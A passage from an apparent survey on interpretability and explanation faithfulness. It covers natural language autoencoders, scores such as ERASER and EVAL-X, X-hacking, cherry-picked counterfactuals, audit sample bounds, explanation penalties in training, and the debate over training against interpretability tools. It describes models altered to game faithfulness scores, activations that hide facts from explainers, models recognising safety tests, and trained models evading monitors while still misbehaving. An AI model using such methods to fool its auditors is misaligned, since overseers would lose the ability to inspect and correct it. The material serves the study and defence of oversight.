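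The target model was frozen in all these experiments, as it is in the standard method that Anthropic describes. Training on the reconstruction error changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor but not the model whose activations they describe. The explainer pair made the code, and the target model would have had the same activations without an explainer. In the case of codes in selected pixels or words, one of the networks that made the code also made the decision. Dingeto's result shows encoding between two explainers, so it provides no evidence that a learner shapes explanations of itself.

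### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even without a code, a good reconstruction leaves part of the explanation untested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of an activation explained as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without much effect on the score.

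Šekrst and Geld apply this to Anthropic's work on whether models recognise safety tests. Anthropic reports that in a test of destructive coding, the model never mentioned being tested, but explanations showed signs that it recognised the test in 16% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% of transcripts from ordinary use. The figures also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic or steered the model's sense of being tested up or down. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

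In the steering experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" did change the model's choices, but Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering tested the claim and the reconstruction score did not. This seems right, and it suggests a practical check. An auditor can edit the part of an explanation that says what a state does, steer the model with the resulting difference, and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld recommend such checks on a sample of claims, with stricter requirements where a mistake would do serious harm. They also want reports to separate the words that identify a state from claims about its role, and to publish how often the claims that people can check are false.

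Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the explanations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two details changed. Another language model read the verbaliser's explanation and tried to pick out the true account. Because wording alone can give the answer away, Denamganaï counted only how much better the second model did than when it was given an explanation from another conversation.

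On a scale where 100% means a perfect ranking, the explanations gave an improvement of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript gave 92% to 100%. The explanations were much more useful for recognising which conversation an activation came from. So they usually captured the subject, but not enough detail to rule out a similar false account.

The verbaliser isn't responsible for all of this loss. One activation near the end of a conversation may not contain every detail of it, and a probe that read the activation directly improved the ranking by only 17%. In a different test, Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out whether the hint changed their answers. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about its effect.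 A verbaliser would be most valuable for this kind of information about the model's processing, because a transcript doesn't provide it.

### When the target model is trained as well

When the target model changes, its explainer can become outdated, as the robot's decision tree did. Dingeto fitted probes to small models and then continued to train the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes performed little better than chance. The activations still held the information in a different arrangement, and a linear map with a constant shift restored every probe. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations and no labels. Auditors can therefore correct this kind of drift with little data, if they know they need to. Torrielli and colleagues' verbalisers kept working on fine-tuned models, but those models had received only small adapters, so their activations may have changed less.

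While the target model is frozen, the reconstruction error can fall only if the verbaliser and reconstructor improve. If the error is added to the target model's own training, it can also fall because the model's activations become easier to describe. Suppose an activation in the robot's planner records a crowd and the parcel's weight, but the explanation mentions only the crowd. Training could reduce the error by adding the parcel's weight to the explanation or by removing it from the activation.

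Dingeto tried a version of this objective, which pulled each activation towards its own reconstruction. At every strength tested, facts about the story disappeared from the activation, while the model predicted text as well as before. Newly trained probes couldn't recover the facts either, so they had been lost and not just encoded differently. The model may still have been able to use the earlier words to make its predictions.

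Here pressure from an explanation score did change the learner. The change fits the definition of gaming, since training favoured it because of the score and the explanations did not become more faithful accounts of how the model predicts text. The explanations may leave out less of what remains in the activation, but an auditor learns less from them about the model, which behaves as it did before.

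Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims, with the target model unchanged, did not improve individual claims, according to a separate audit. Instead, the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences in ways that changed how the scoring method counted them.

#### Keeping chosen facts readable

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, trains the target model on outside facts instead of its own reconstruction. Developers choose some content, such as which words appeared recently, and attach small linear predictors that must read it from the activation. The model then minimises

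total loss = text-prediction loss + w · predictors' loss,

where w sets the weight of the second part. The predictors read the activation directly, so there is no text between them in which a code could develop, and removing a chosen fact from the activation now increases the loss.

In the synthetic stories, new probes could read all the chosen content, and newly trained verbalisers stated it correctly almost every time. No codes appeared in any of the five runs. The explanation of Mia's story now named the forest and the compass, and the reconstruction relied on both. RECAP technically resembles manipulation, because developers deliberately change a model's explanations while leaving its behaviour nearly the same, but here the change made the explanations more accurate.

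The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a word that had appeared than to one that hadn't, where guessing would give 0.5. RECAP raised this from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. But only 44% of the words the verbaliser stated had appeared, compared with 6% without RECAP. False words that the reconstruction relied on became less common but didn't disappear. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the verbaliser's claims.

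An attack on the explanations showed why the reconstruction score can't be used to check whether their words are true. An adversary replaced a true word with the false word that best preserved the score, which lowered the score about 87% less than a random false word did. With RECAP, a probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while on the ordinary model it did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set.

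Keeping 64 words readable increased the text-prediction loss by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. This was too small to distinguish from no increase. With 512 words, the loss increased by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 13% to 18% less probability. Most words in the larger set were rare, so the predictors could reduce their loss by always predicting "absent". This problem wasn't visible in their loss, but a new probe found nothing readable in the activation. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

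When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. Using the predictors at every tenth step preserved most of the gain. Developers can't add RECAP to a frozen model, and nobody has tested it on a frontier model.

RECAP shows that an activation contains a fact, but not that the model uses it. In Dingeto's experiments, altering the activation that held the chosen content barely changed the model's behaviour. An engineer could therefore read "crowd" reliably from a robot trained this way and still not know whether the crowd had affected its route.

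## Scores for faithfulness and what happens when they become targets

The direct way to find out whether the crowd affected the robot's route is to remove the crowd and see whether the route changes. A common type of faithfulness score applies the same test to text. An explainer highlights part of a text, an evaluator deletes some of the text, and the score measures how much the model's confidence changes.

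Write f for the model's confidence in the label it predicts from the full text x, and e for the highlighted words. ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses two scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone).

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because a model should become less confident when it loses the words it relied on. The explanation's sufficiency should be near zero, because the model should be almost as confident with only those words. Suppose a classifier's confidence that a film review is positive is 0.95. It falls to 0.70 without the highlighted words and to 0.90 with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.25 and sufficiency is 0.05.

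Confidence may have fallen by 0.25 because the classifier relied on the highlighted words, or because it is less sure of any text with missing words. If deleting the same number of random words lowers its confidence by 0.20, the choice of words accounts for only 0.05 of the drop.

Suppose a developer alters the classifier so that it becomes less confident on any shortened text. Its confidence without the highlighted words falls to 0.05, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.90. The prediction and highlighted words for the full review stay the same. This change would make the other score much worse, because the highlighted words alone are also a shortened text. To improve both scores, the model has to distinguish a review with the highlighted words removed from a text containing only those words.

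### Better scores for the same explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* showed that a model can easily raise its faithfulness scores. The researchers trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a whole text, a set of highlighted words, or the text without those words. The altered model passed whole texts to the original classifier. It reported full confidence in the associated label when given only the highlighted words, and no confidence in that label when given the text without them.

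They highlighted a tenth of each text with LIME, with each of two methods that use the network's internals, and at random. These are the results on film reviews.

| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
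| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The altered classifier was as accurate on whole reviews as the original. Sufficiency had little room to improve, because the original classifier's confidence already averaged 85.8% when it was given only the highlighted words. Its confidence was 77.7% when it was given only the remaining words, and the alteration cut that to 1.6%.

Random words on the altered model scored much higher for comprehensiveness than LIME's words on the original one, so an evaluator who compared only scores would prefer explanations that have nothing to do with the model. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives f(e alone) − f(x without e), which can't exceed 1. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, this difference rose from 0.16 to 1 for LIME. The detector's mistakes lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 1.5 points on some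 other datasets.

People built this detector, as Slack and colleagues built theirs for LIME and SHAP. Here, though, the explanations stayed the same and only their scores changed. Training that rewarded comprehensiveness could in principle arrive at the same solution, because how a model answers shortened texts doesn't affect its performance on whole ones.

EVAL-X is immune to this trick because a separate model reads the highlighted words. The same researchers raised its scores in two other ways. One scheme takes only the predicted label from the classifier, then lists the words in the review that are most typical of training reviews with that label. EVAL-X recovered the correct label for 61.5% of reviews from one such word, 83.7% from ten and 92.4% from a hundred, compared with the classifier's own 92.5%. The researchers treated a drop of more than 10% as the sign of a code, so the ten-word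 and hundred-word explanations passed, while the one-word explanations would have been caught.

The other scheme trains copies of EVAL-X on the same data and searches each review for words that make the copies give the desired answer. A single word chosen this way from each review led the real EVAL-X to the correct label 84% of the time. An evaluator is therefore independent only while developers can't build a good copy of it. The same would apply to the fresh reconstructors that exposed codes in natural language autoencoders if someone trained against copies of them.

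The first scheme is still a code, even though "wonderful" is real evidence that a review is positive and a reader might find the list convincing. The scheme has no information about which words the classifier used, so its list could be faithful only by luck. It also leaves out any evidence in the review for the opposite label. EVAL-X measures whether words predict a label, so a high score is not evidence that the model relied on them.

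Each of the available repairs fixes part of this. ROAR retrains the model on texts without the highlighted words, so the model learns to handle gaps and a detector attached to the original has no effect. However, the retrained model isn't the one people wanted explained. Another proposal adds randomly shortened texts to the original training data, which makes a fall in confidence less likely to come from the strangeness of the text, though a developer could still attach a detector afterwards. Puli and colleagues' later score, STRIPE-X, penalises encoding and should in principle give low scores to both schemes that fooled EVAL-X, but it too scores the words against the label without examining the classifier.

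### Choosing a model for its explanation

A developer can also choose which model to keep, without altering any model or score. *X Hacking* tested how often this would work. On each of 23 public datasets, the researchers trained a standard random forest and noted which feature had the largest SHAP values on average. They then let an automated tool train other models for an hour, kept those that were more accurate than the forest, and checked whether the forest's top feature had dropped out of the top three.

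The search found no such model for about a third of the datasets. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model qualified. In the heart disease data, the search also found several models that were more accurate but whose SHAP values reversed the apparent effect of a person's height.

The researchers then wrote a search for models with both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for the chosen feature. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, and for 14 of those it took less than six minutes. But for 20 of the 92 features they tried to suppress, it found nothing acceptable in twelve hours. A feature is hard to suppress without losing accuracy unless another feature carries the same information, so that a model can use that one instead. For the delivery robot, a vendor could choose between a network that responds to people and one that responds to the visiting-hours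 sign, but would struggle to find an accurate one that ignored the parcel's weight.

These results don't show that the new explanations were wrong. A random forest with default settings is an arbitrary starting point, and some of the reordering may be noise because the SHAP values were estimated from 100 test cases. The researchers present no evidence that anyone has used the method to mislead people.

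This kind of selection can happen without a deceptive model, because the surviving model's SHAP values can be correct. The harm depends on what people conclude from them. A scientist who uses them to report that height lowers the risk of heart disease misleads readers if equally good models show the opposite. The risk is lower for a hospital that wants to know how its own robot makes decisions, because the surviving network is the one that controls the robot.

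It may not need a deceptive person either. Suppose engineers score the explanations of twenty robots and keep the one that scores highest. Each score is the explanation's faithfulness plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The winner's score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and half of that lead will typically be error. If the twenty explanations hardly differ in faithfulness, nearly all of the lead will be error. The engineers report the score honestly, but it is too high. Scoring the winner again on fresh trips would correct for chance errors in the first sample, but not for a flaw in the score itself.

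In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on a real leaderboard, HotpotQA. Systems on it answer a question and select the sentences that support the answer, and they are ranked by how well both match the ones people chose. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, then compared the ratings with the ranking score over a moving twelve-month window. The correlation fell from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings it became negative.

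This would be expected if teams kept whatever raised their score. But with only ten real systems, each window contains few of them, and the correlations could easily change by chance. The ratings also cover whether people found the explanations useful and consistent, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### When the two sides want different things

How much this matters depends on who chooses the explanation and why. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, whereas a bank that has refused someone a loan would prefer one that the applicant can't use against it.

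The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the exact model, and for methods such as SHAP, the reference data too. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On breast tumour data, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to tell the SHAP explanations of a 96% accurate classifier from those of one trained on random labels.

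The robot's latest trip illustrates how the reference data can affect SHAP values. The robot took the ramp because there was a crowd and the parcel was light, and the vendor now computes them for that trip.

| Reference trips | Credit to the crowd | Credit to the light parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, heavy parcel | ½ | ½ |
| Crowded corridor, heavy parcel | 0 | 1 |
| Empty corridor, light parcel | 1 | 0 |

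Every row is correct, because each compares the trip with something different. A vendor who would rather not discuss how the robot behaves around people can cite the middle row and say the decision was about weight.

*Counterfactual explanations* leave even more choice. They name a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income for someone who was refused a loan. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared several counterfactual algorithms on one rejected credit applicant. According to one, the applicant only needed a bank account. Another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex. A provider could put any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms, and the result would still be technically correct. Developers who don't intend to mislead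 anyone also often choose arbitrarily. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers settled disagreements between explanations by rules such as personal preference.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the provider's explanations. To check whether the explanations relate to the model at all, an examiner must be able to query the model, and an examiner who can do that can test for discrimination directly. Bordt and colleagues admit that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but the examiner, rather than the provider, designs and runs them.

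They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. That is right about short summaries, as the robot's three rows show, but some explanations are false whichever reference trips are used. One example is the claim that the ramp was the shorter way.

### How many cases an audit needs

The people affected by a model often can't query it. They have only the decisions and explanations they received, which they can pool. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many of these an auditor would need.

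In this setup, a local explanation consists of a region around the case in question and a simple rule for that region. For example, the vendor might say that the robot takes the ramp whenever the crowd and the parcel are similar to those in this case. The explanation's error is the share of cases in the region where the rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a limit γ, say 10%, and wants to know what share of all explanations have errors above it.

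Only cases that fall inside a region can test its rule. Let λ be the share of all cases that falls inside the smallest region. If one trip in 10,000 resembles the trip in question, a log of 5,000 trips will probably contain no other trip to compare it with. The paper proves that this obstacle is fundamental. For any auditing method, there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate will be too inaccurate at least a third of the time, unless the number of cases exceeds

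c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε)),

where ε is the error the auditor will tolerate in the estimate and c and c′ are constants. For small ε, the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. In the other direction, there is an auditing method that succeeds with about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the limit γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the final share.

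The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation with a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 inputs, this limit on coverage is less than one case in a billion.

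They infer that groups of users can never verify the explanations of typical modern models. This is a worst-case result, and they accept that some explanations of small tables are auditable. The result also doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP specifies no region. A group that can't estimate the overall error rate may still catch a false statement, because a single trip on which the robot breaks a rule disproves the claim that it always follows that rule.

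An auditor who can submit new inputs is much better placed, because they can test as many cases in a region as they like. But those cases have to be realistic, which was the difficulty with LIME. Passing the audit isn't enough either, because an explanation that covers only the case itself is never wrong but gives no information about other cases.

### Cherry-picked explanations

Even an auditor with full access may not be able to tell whether a provider hid a better explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of a woman whose loan application fails. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it as a man. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her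 the second explanation, which changes only her sex.

In the paper's resulting definition, a provider declares its models, its explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one that the real procedure could have produced.

In one test on census data, the provider generated ten explanations per person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When it claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual record, an auditor who reran the procedure for ten people found the discrepancy. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancy for the same ten people, because several explanations often tied for fewest and the provider could pick freely among them. Among the first 100 people, the deception was detectable in eight cases. At that rate,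 a random sample of ten would miss it 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

A more careful provider would look at the candidates first and declare a ranking rule afterwards. Several respectable rules are available, and one may well rank the convenient explanation first. Rerunning the procedure will then confirm that ranking. So a successful rerun proves that the declared procedure could have produced the explanation, but not that the provider tried nothing else.

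If the provider doesn't disclose its random seeds, ordinary variation between runs makes it harder to detect that sensitive features are being hidden. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor can't assume that hiding sensitive features makes explanations look worse. The researchers also prove that detection is impossible if the auditor has only the explanations and the provider could have used any model, method and ranking. Detection may be possible if the provider commits to a simple type of model, because the explanations may then imply a pattern that no model of that type could produce.

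### More access and fewer choices

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see more access to the model as the only way forward. With the code and weights, an auditor can rerun explanations, choose the test inputs and look for an attached detector like the one that raised the ERASER scores. But the fine-tuned networks that Bareeva and colleagues used to disguise a rifle detector had no added parts. Selection is even harder to detect this way, because the model the developer kept holds no information about the ones the developer discarded.

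For that case, *X Hacking* suggests that auditors train many reasonable models on the same data and plot their explanations. If the reported SHAP value is in the tail of that distribution, the developer may have searched for a model that produced it. But an honest developer can also end up in the tail, and the auditor's models may differ from the ones the developer would reasonably have considered, so the plot can justify questions but not an accusation. Complete records of the models the developer discarded would be better evidence.

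The alternative is to fix the choices beforehand, so that a provider cannot choose a method after seeing its results. *X Hacking* recommends that researchers register their analysis in advance, and the work on cherry-picking recommends common standards for each industry and policies that fix the random seeds.

They also give the developer a known target. Someone who knows exactly which explainer an auditor will use can train a model against it, as the researchers did with copies of EVAL-X. To reduce this problem, the hospital and the vendor could agree on SHAP and on a rule for drawing reference trips, and the auditor could draw the trips only after the vendor has delivered the finished network. The vendor then couldn't tune the network to those particular trips, although it could still tune it to SHAP in general.

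### Testing claims by intervention

A different approach is to treat explanations as possibly wrong and test what they imply about the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, called FAX, in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. It explains policies that play Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. A language model uses SHAP and other methods to draft an explanation. It then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the policy. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the game state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It drops or rewrites claims that fail and doesn't present untested ones as facts.

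Another copy of the language model reads each explanation and makes five predictions about what the policy would do in altered states. The researchers then run the policy in those states and score the explanation by counting the correct predictions. Over 41 scenarios, FAX scored 0.46 and the best alternative scored 0.20. Without the tests, FAX scored 0.17. When asked to reconsider its draft, still without tests, it scored 0.18, so the gain came from running the policy rather than from rewriting. The untested explanations were just as fluent and relevant, so a reader would have had no reason to trust them less.

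More than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were still wrong. The comparison may also favor FAX somewhat, because the system and the score both work by editing game states, and an explanation that reports a few tested facts may lead to easier predictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't test whether people understood the policies better. The checks more than doubled the amount of text the language model had to process.

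Their results on ordinary tables show another way such a score can mislead. Explanations from a language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and the 0.50 expected from guessing. The language model probably relied on general knowledge about what predicts diabetes or bad debts. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell below that of FAX, which scored 0.71. Measuring faithfulness therefore requires models whose behavior can't be guessed from general knowledge.

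FAX also answers part of Bordt and colleagues' objection. An examiner who can query a model still has to decide which of many possible tests to run, and even an unreliable explanation can suggest a few. For example, the robot's engineers might think of switching off the visiting-hours sign only after a heatmap highlights it.

Like the other scores, this kind of test would be weaker if a developer trained against it. A policy that could recognise edited states might behave as its explanation predicts in those states and differently elsewhere. Switching off a real sign is harder to recognise as a test, because signs also fail outside tests.

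## Putting explanations into the training objective

Developers also train against explanation scores to improve models. If a heatmap shows that the delivery robot responds to the visiting-hours sign instead of the people in the corridor, its engineers can add a penalty whenever the heatmap highlights the sign. Heo and colleagues used a loss of the same form to produce false heatmaps, so a lower penalty doesn't prove that the robot has stopped using the sign.

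### Penalising the wrong reasons

A model meant to help prioritise pneumonia patients learned from hospital records that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite this case as a reason to train models for the right explanation as well as the right answer. In their method, an expert fills in a table A, with a 1 wherever feature d should not matter for example n and a 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises

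−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term penalises wrong predictions. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The second term squares the gradient on every marked feature, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the network does no better than guessing.

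Their main test added a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit in MNIST. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, while a network trained and tested on plain digits reached 96% test accuracy. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for plain digits.

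The method can also switch a network between two rules that work equally well. In a set of tiny coloured images, a network could classify by the corners or by the top row, and without the method it always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it use the top row. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

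### Two ways to lower the penalty

A network can lower the second term by no longer using the marked feature, or by using it in a way that doesn't show up in the gradient. The robot's score, sign + c · (crowd − sign), has a gradient of 1 − c with respect to the sign, so penalizing that gradient pushes c towards 1, where the robot responds only to the crowd. A model this simple can't lower the penalty without relying less on the sign.

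A neural network is more flexible. The grey squares have only ten shades, spaced 25 apart, because the researchers set the shade to 255 minus 25 times the digit. A network could respond to the shade with a staircase function that is flat at each of these ten values and jumps between them. Its gradient on the square would then be zero for every training image, even though the shade alone would determine its answer.

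The penalty has another gap. With two classes, the derivative inside the brackets works out as

(1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x,

where p is the predicted probability of one class and z is its log-odds. This is zero when p is one half. The penalty therefore ignores cases where the network is undecided, even though a small influence from the marked feature could tip the decision there.

Ross and colleagues call gradients "necessarily faithful" to the model. A gradient correctly measures the effect of a tiny change, but it can be zero for a feature the model uses, as it is between the steps of a staircase network. The paper's test accuracy results are better evidence that the corrected network largely stopped using the squares, because a staircase network that still used them would have been misled by their random shades.

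Training probably reached this solution because the digits were easy to classify, while a staircase needs steep slopes and therefore large weights, which the third term penalises. If the digits had been illegible, using the shade would have been the only way to predict the training labels.

### Correcting with one method and checking with another

*Explanatory interactive learning* (XIL) repeats such corrections in a cycle: a model explains a decision, a person marks what is wrong with the explanation, and training adjusts the model. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) corrected a model with one explanation method and checked the result with another. They also added grey squares to images of digits, but used a convolutional network, which the squares misled less. Their *wrong-reason score* is the percentage of the square's area that an explanation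 highlights.

| | No correction | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Both penalties | Corrected images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Score on gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Score on integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| Score on Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 14.7 |
| Score on LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 36.9 |

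Each penalty worked best on the explanation method it used. After training with the gradient penalty, gradients no longer highlighted the squares, but LIME still highlighted about a third of their area. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a good score on the method used for training doesn't show whether the model still relies on the wrong feature.

The LIME scores don't prove that the network still used the squares either. The network was as accurate as one trained without them, which would be surprising if random shades still affected many of its answers. LIME may highlight corners even when a network doesn't use them. Running it on a network that had never encountered a grey square would show how much of the remaining score is due to LIME.

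The last column shows results for a method that adds corrected images to the training data without changing the loss. It was as accurate as the gradient penalty, although its gradients still highlighted 7.3% of the squares' area. The penalty reduced that figure to zero, but with no visible improvement in behaviour. The zero may be a mild case of gaming, but accuracy can't settle this, because a network might use the squares slightly without making more mistakes.

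Rewarding a network for highlighting the right region was less reliable. On digits, this raised accuracy to 96.6% but hardly changed most wrong-reason scores. On pictures of clothes with the same kind of squares, accuracy stayed at 58%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 89%.

### An explainer that helps choose what an agent practises

In reinforcement learning, an explanation can affect training without appearing in the loss, by influencing which tasks an agent practises. Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *REVEAL-IT*, tried this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a task such as heating an egg and putting it away consists of many steps. Their system repeats a cycle:

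1. The agent trains on a series of sub-tasks with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. The system measures progress on each sub-task as the expected reward under the new policy minus that under the old one.
3. It draws the policy network as a graph that shows how much each weight changed.
4. One network learns to predict progress from the graph, and another, the explainer, picks out the weight changes that matter most to this prediction.
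5. The system chooses the next sub-tasks by their progress, or occasionally at random.

The agent completed 80% of the household tasks, compared with 91% for people and 4% for PPO, a standard algorithm, used alone. When each of two existing explainers replaced the new one, the agent completed 64% and 52%. Results on six standard control tasks were more mixed. With 10% to 20% less training, three algorithms did better with the system than without it in 11 of 18 comparisons.

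The policy can affect the explanation because the graph records changes to the policy's weights, and the explanation can affect the policy's training through the choice of sub-tasks. This completes the path that Everitt and colleagues' condition requires, but the learning algorithm may not train the policy to use it. The algorithm updates the policy using rewards from the current sub-task and gives it no credit for which sub-task it practises next. The system also measures progress by running the policy, so a misleading graph can't raise measured progress.

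The published algorithm doesn't use the highlighted weights to choose sub-tasks. The lower success rates with other explainers suggest either that the software contains a link that is missing from the published algorithm, or that results vary a lot between runs.

Ao and colleagues report that, late in training, large weight changes overlapped more with the parts of the network active during testing. They take this as a sign that the explainer understands the policy. But they trained the explainer with those active parts as the correct answers, so the overlap is weak evidence of faithfulness. Their other results measure how well the agent performs, not whether the feedback made explanations less faithful. To test that, they would need to compare these explanations with those of an agent whose sub-tasks came from a fixed list.

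### Tetris agents that copy or avoid a teacher's explanations

Lagiokapa, Loupas and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Gaming Strategy through Explainability in Tetris*, put LIME's scores directly into the loss. Their agents receive four numbers about the board: lines cleared, holes, unevenness and total height. After training a teacher in the usual way, the researchers trained a convergent agent to minimise

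L + ‖e − e_T‖²

and a divergent agent to minimise

L + 1 / (‖e − e_T‖² + ε).

L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, e and e_T are LIME's scores for the agent and the teacher, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A control agent trained on L alone. The agents then played 3,000 games from an empty board and 3,000 from partly played boards.

The divergent agent built much taller stacks than the teacher, while the convergent and control agents both built stacks about as tall as the teacher's. Compared with the control agent, the convergent agent was closer to the teacher in how often it cleared several lines at once, but further from the teacher in how uneven its boards were.

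Lagiokapa and colleagues say their early results suggest that the explanation loss shaped the agents' strategies. Their tests show that these particular agents differed by more than chance variation between games would produce. However, they compared only one agent of each kind, and the control played very differently from the teacher even though both had trained on the ordinary loss. Training several agents of each kind would show how much of the difference came from the explanation loss.

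The added term can change an agent's weights only if training sends gradients back through LIME's linear fit, and the paper doesn't explain how its training does this. If the software treated LIME's scores as fixed numbers, the term had no effect on the weights.

If the gradients do pass through, the agent affects its explanation, which in turn affects its training. The agent could match the teacher's scores by changing only its outputs on LIME's altered inputs, as with the robot. Those inputs may include impossible boards, such as one with holes and no height. The researchers measured how well the agents played, but not whether LIME's scores remained faithful.

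### The case against training on interpretability tools

Developers can also reward a language model according to what a probe detects in its activations, though some researchers think nobody should. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that penalising the thoughts a detector flags partly removes them and partly makes them harder to detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his line "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

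In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, because developers use the tools to find out whether a model is misbehaving. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* makes the same objection to the plans of Goodfire, an interpretability company.

The staircase network shows how this could happen. It still uses the square but lowers the gradient penalty, so the engineers can no longer use gradients to check for the square. Experiments with monitors of language models have sometimes produced models that avoided detection while still misbehaving, and sometimes models that behaved honestly.

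Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but considers the human brain an exception. People can feel rewarded by the belief that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must detect beliefs and respond to them. But according to Byrnes, this reward changes what people want and doesn't directly change the beliefs that triggered it, so it doesn't train the brain to hide them. A language model lacks this separation because the same training changes everything in it. In a later note, Byrnes adds that even the brain-like design could reinforce behaviour that happens to escape detection.

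### The case for trying it

Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that whether internal measures are worse than others is an empirical question. Internal measures may make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model should behave well for reasons other than recognising a test. Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, also doubts that interpretability tools are yet reliable enough to serve as a final check.

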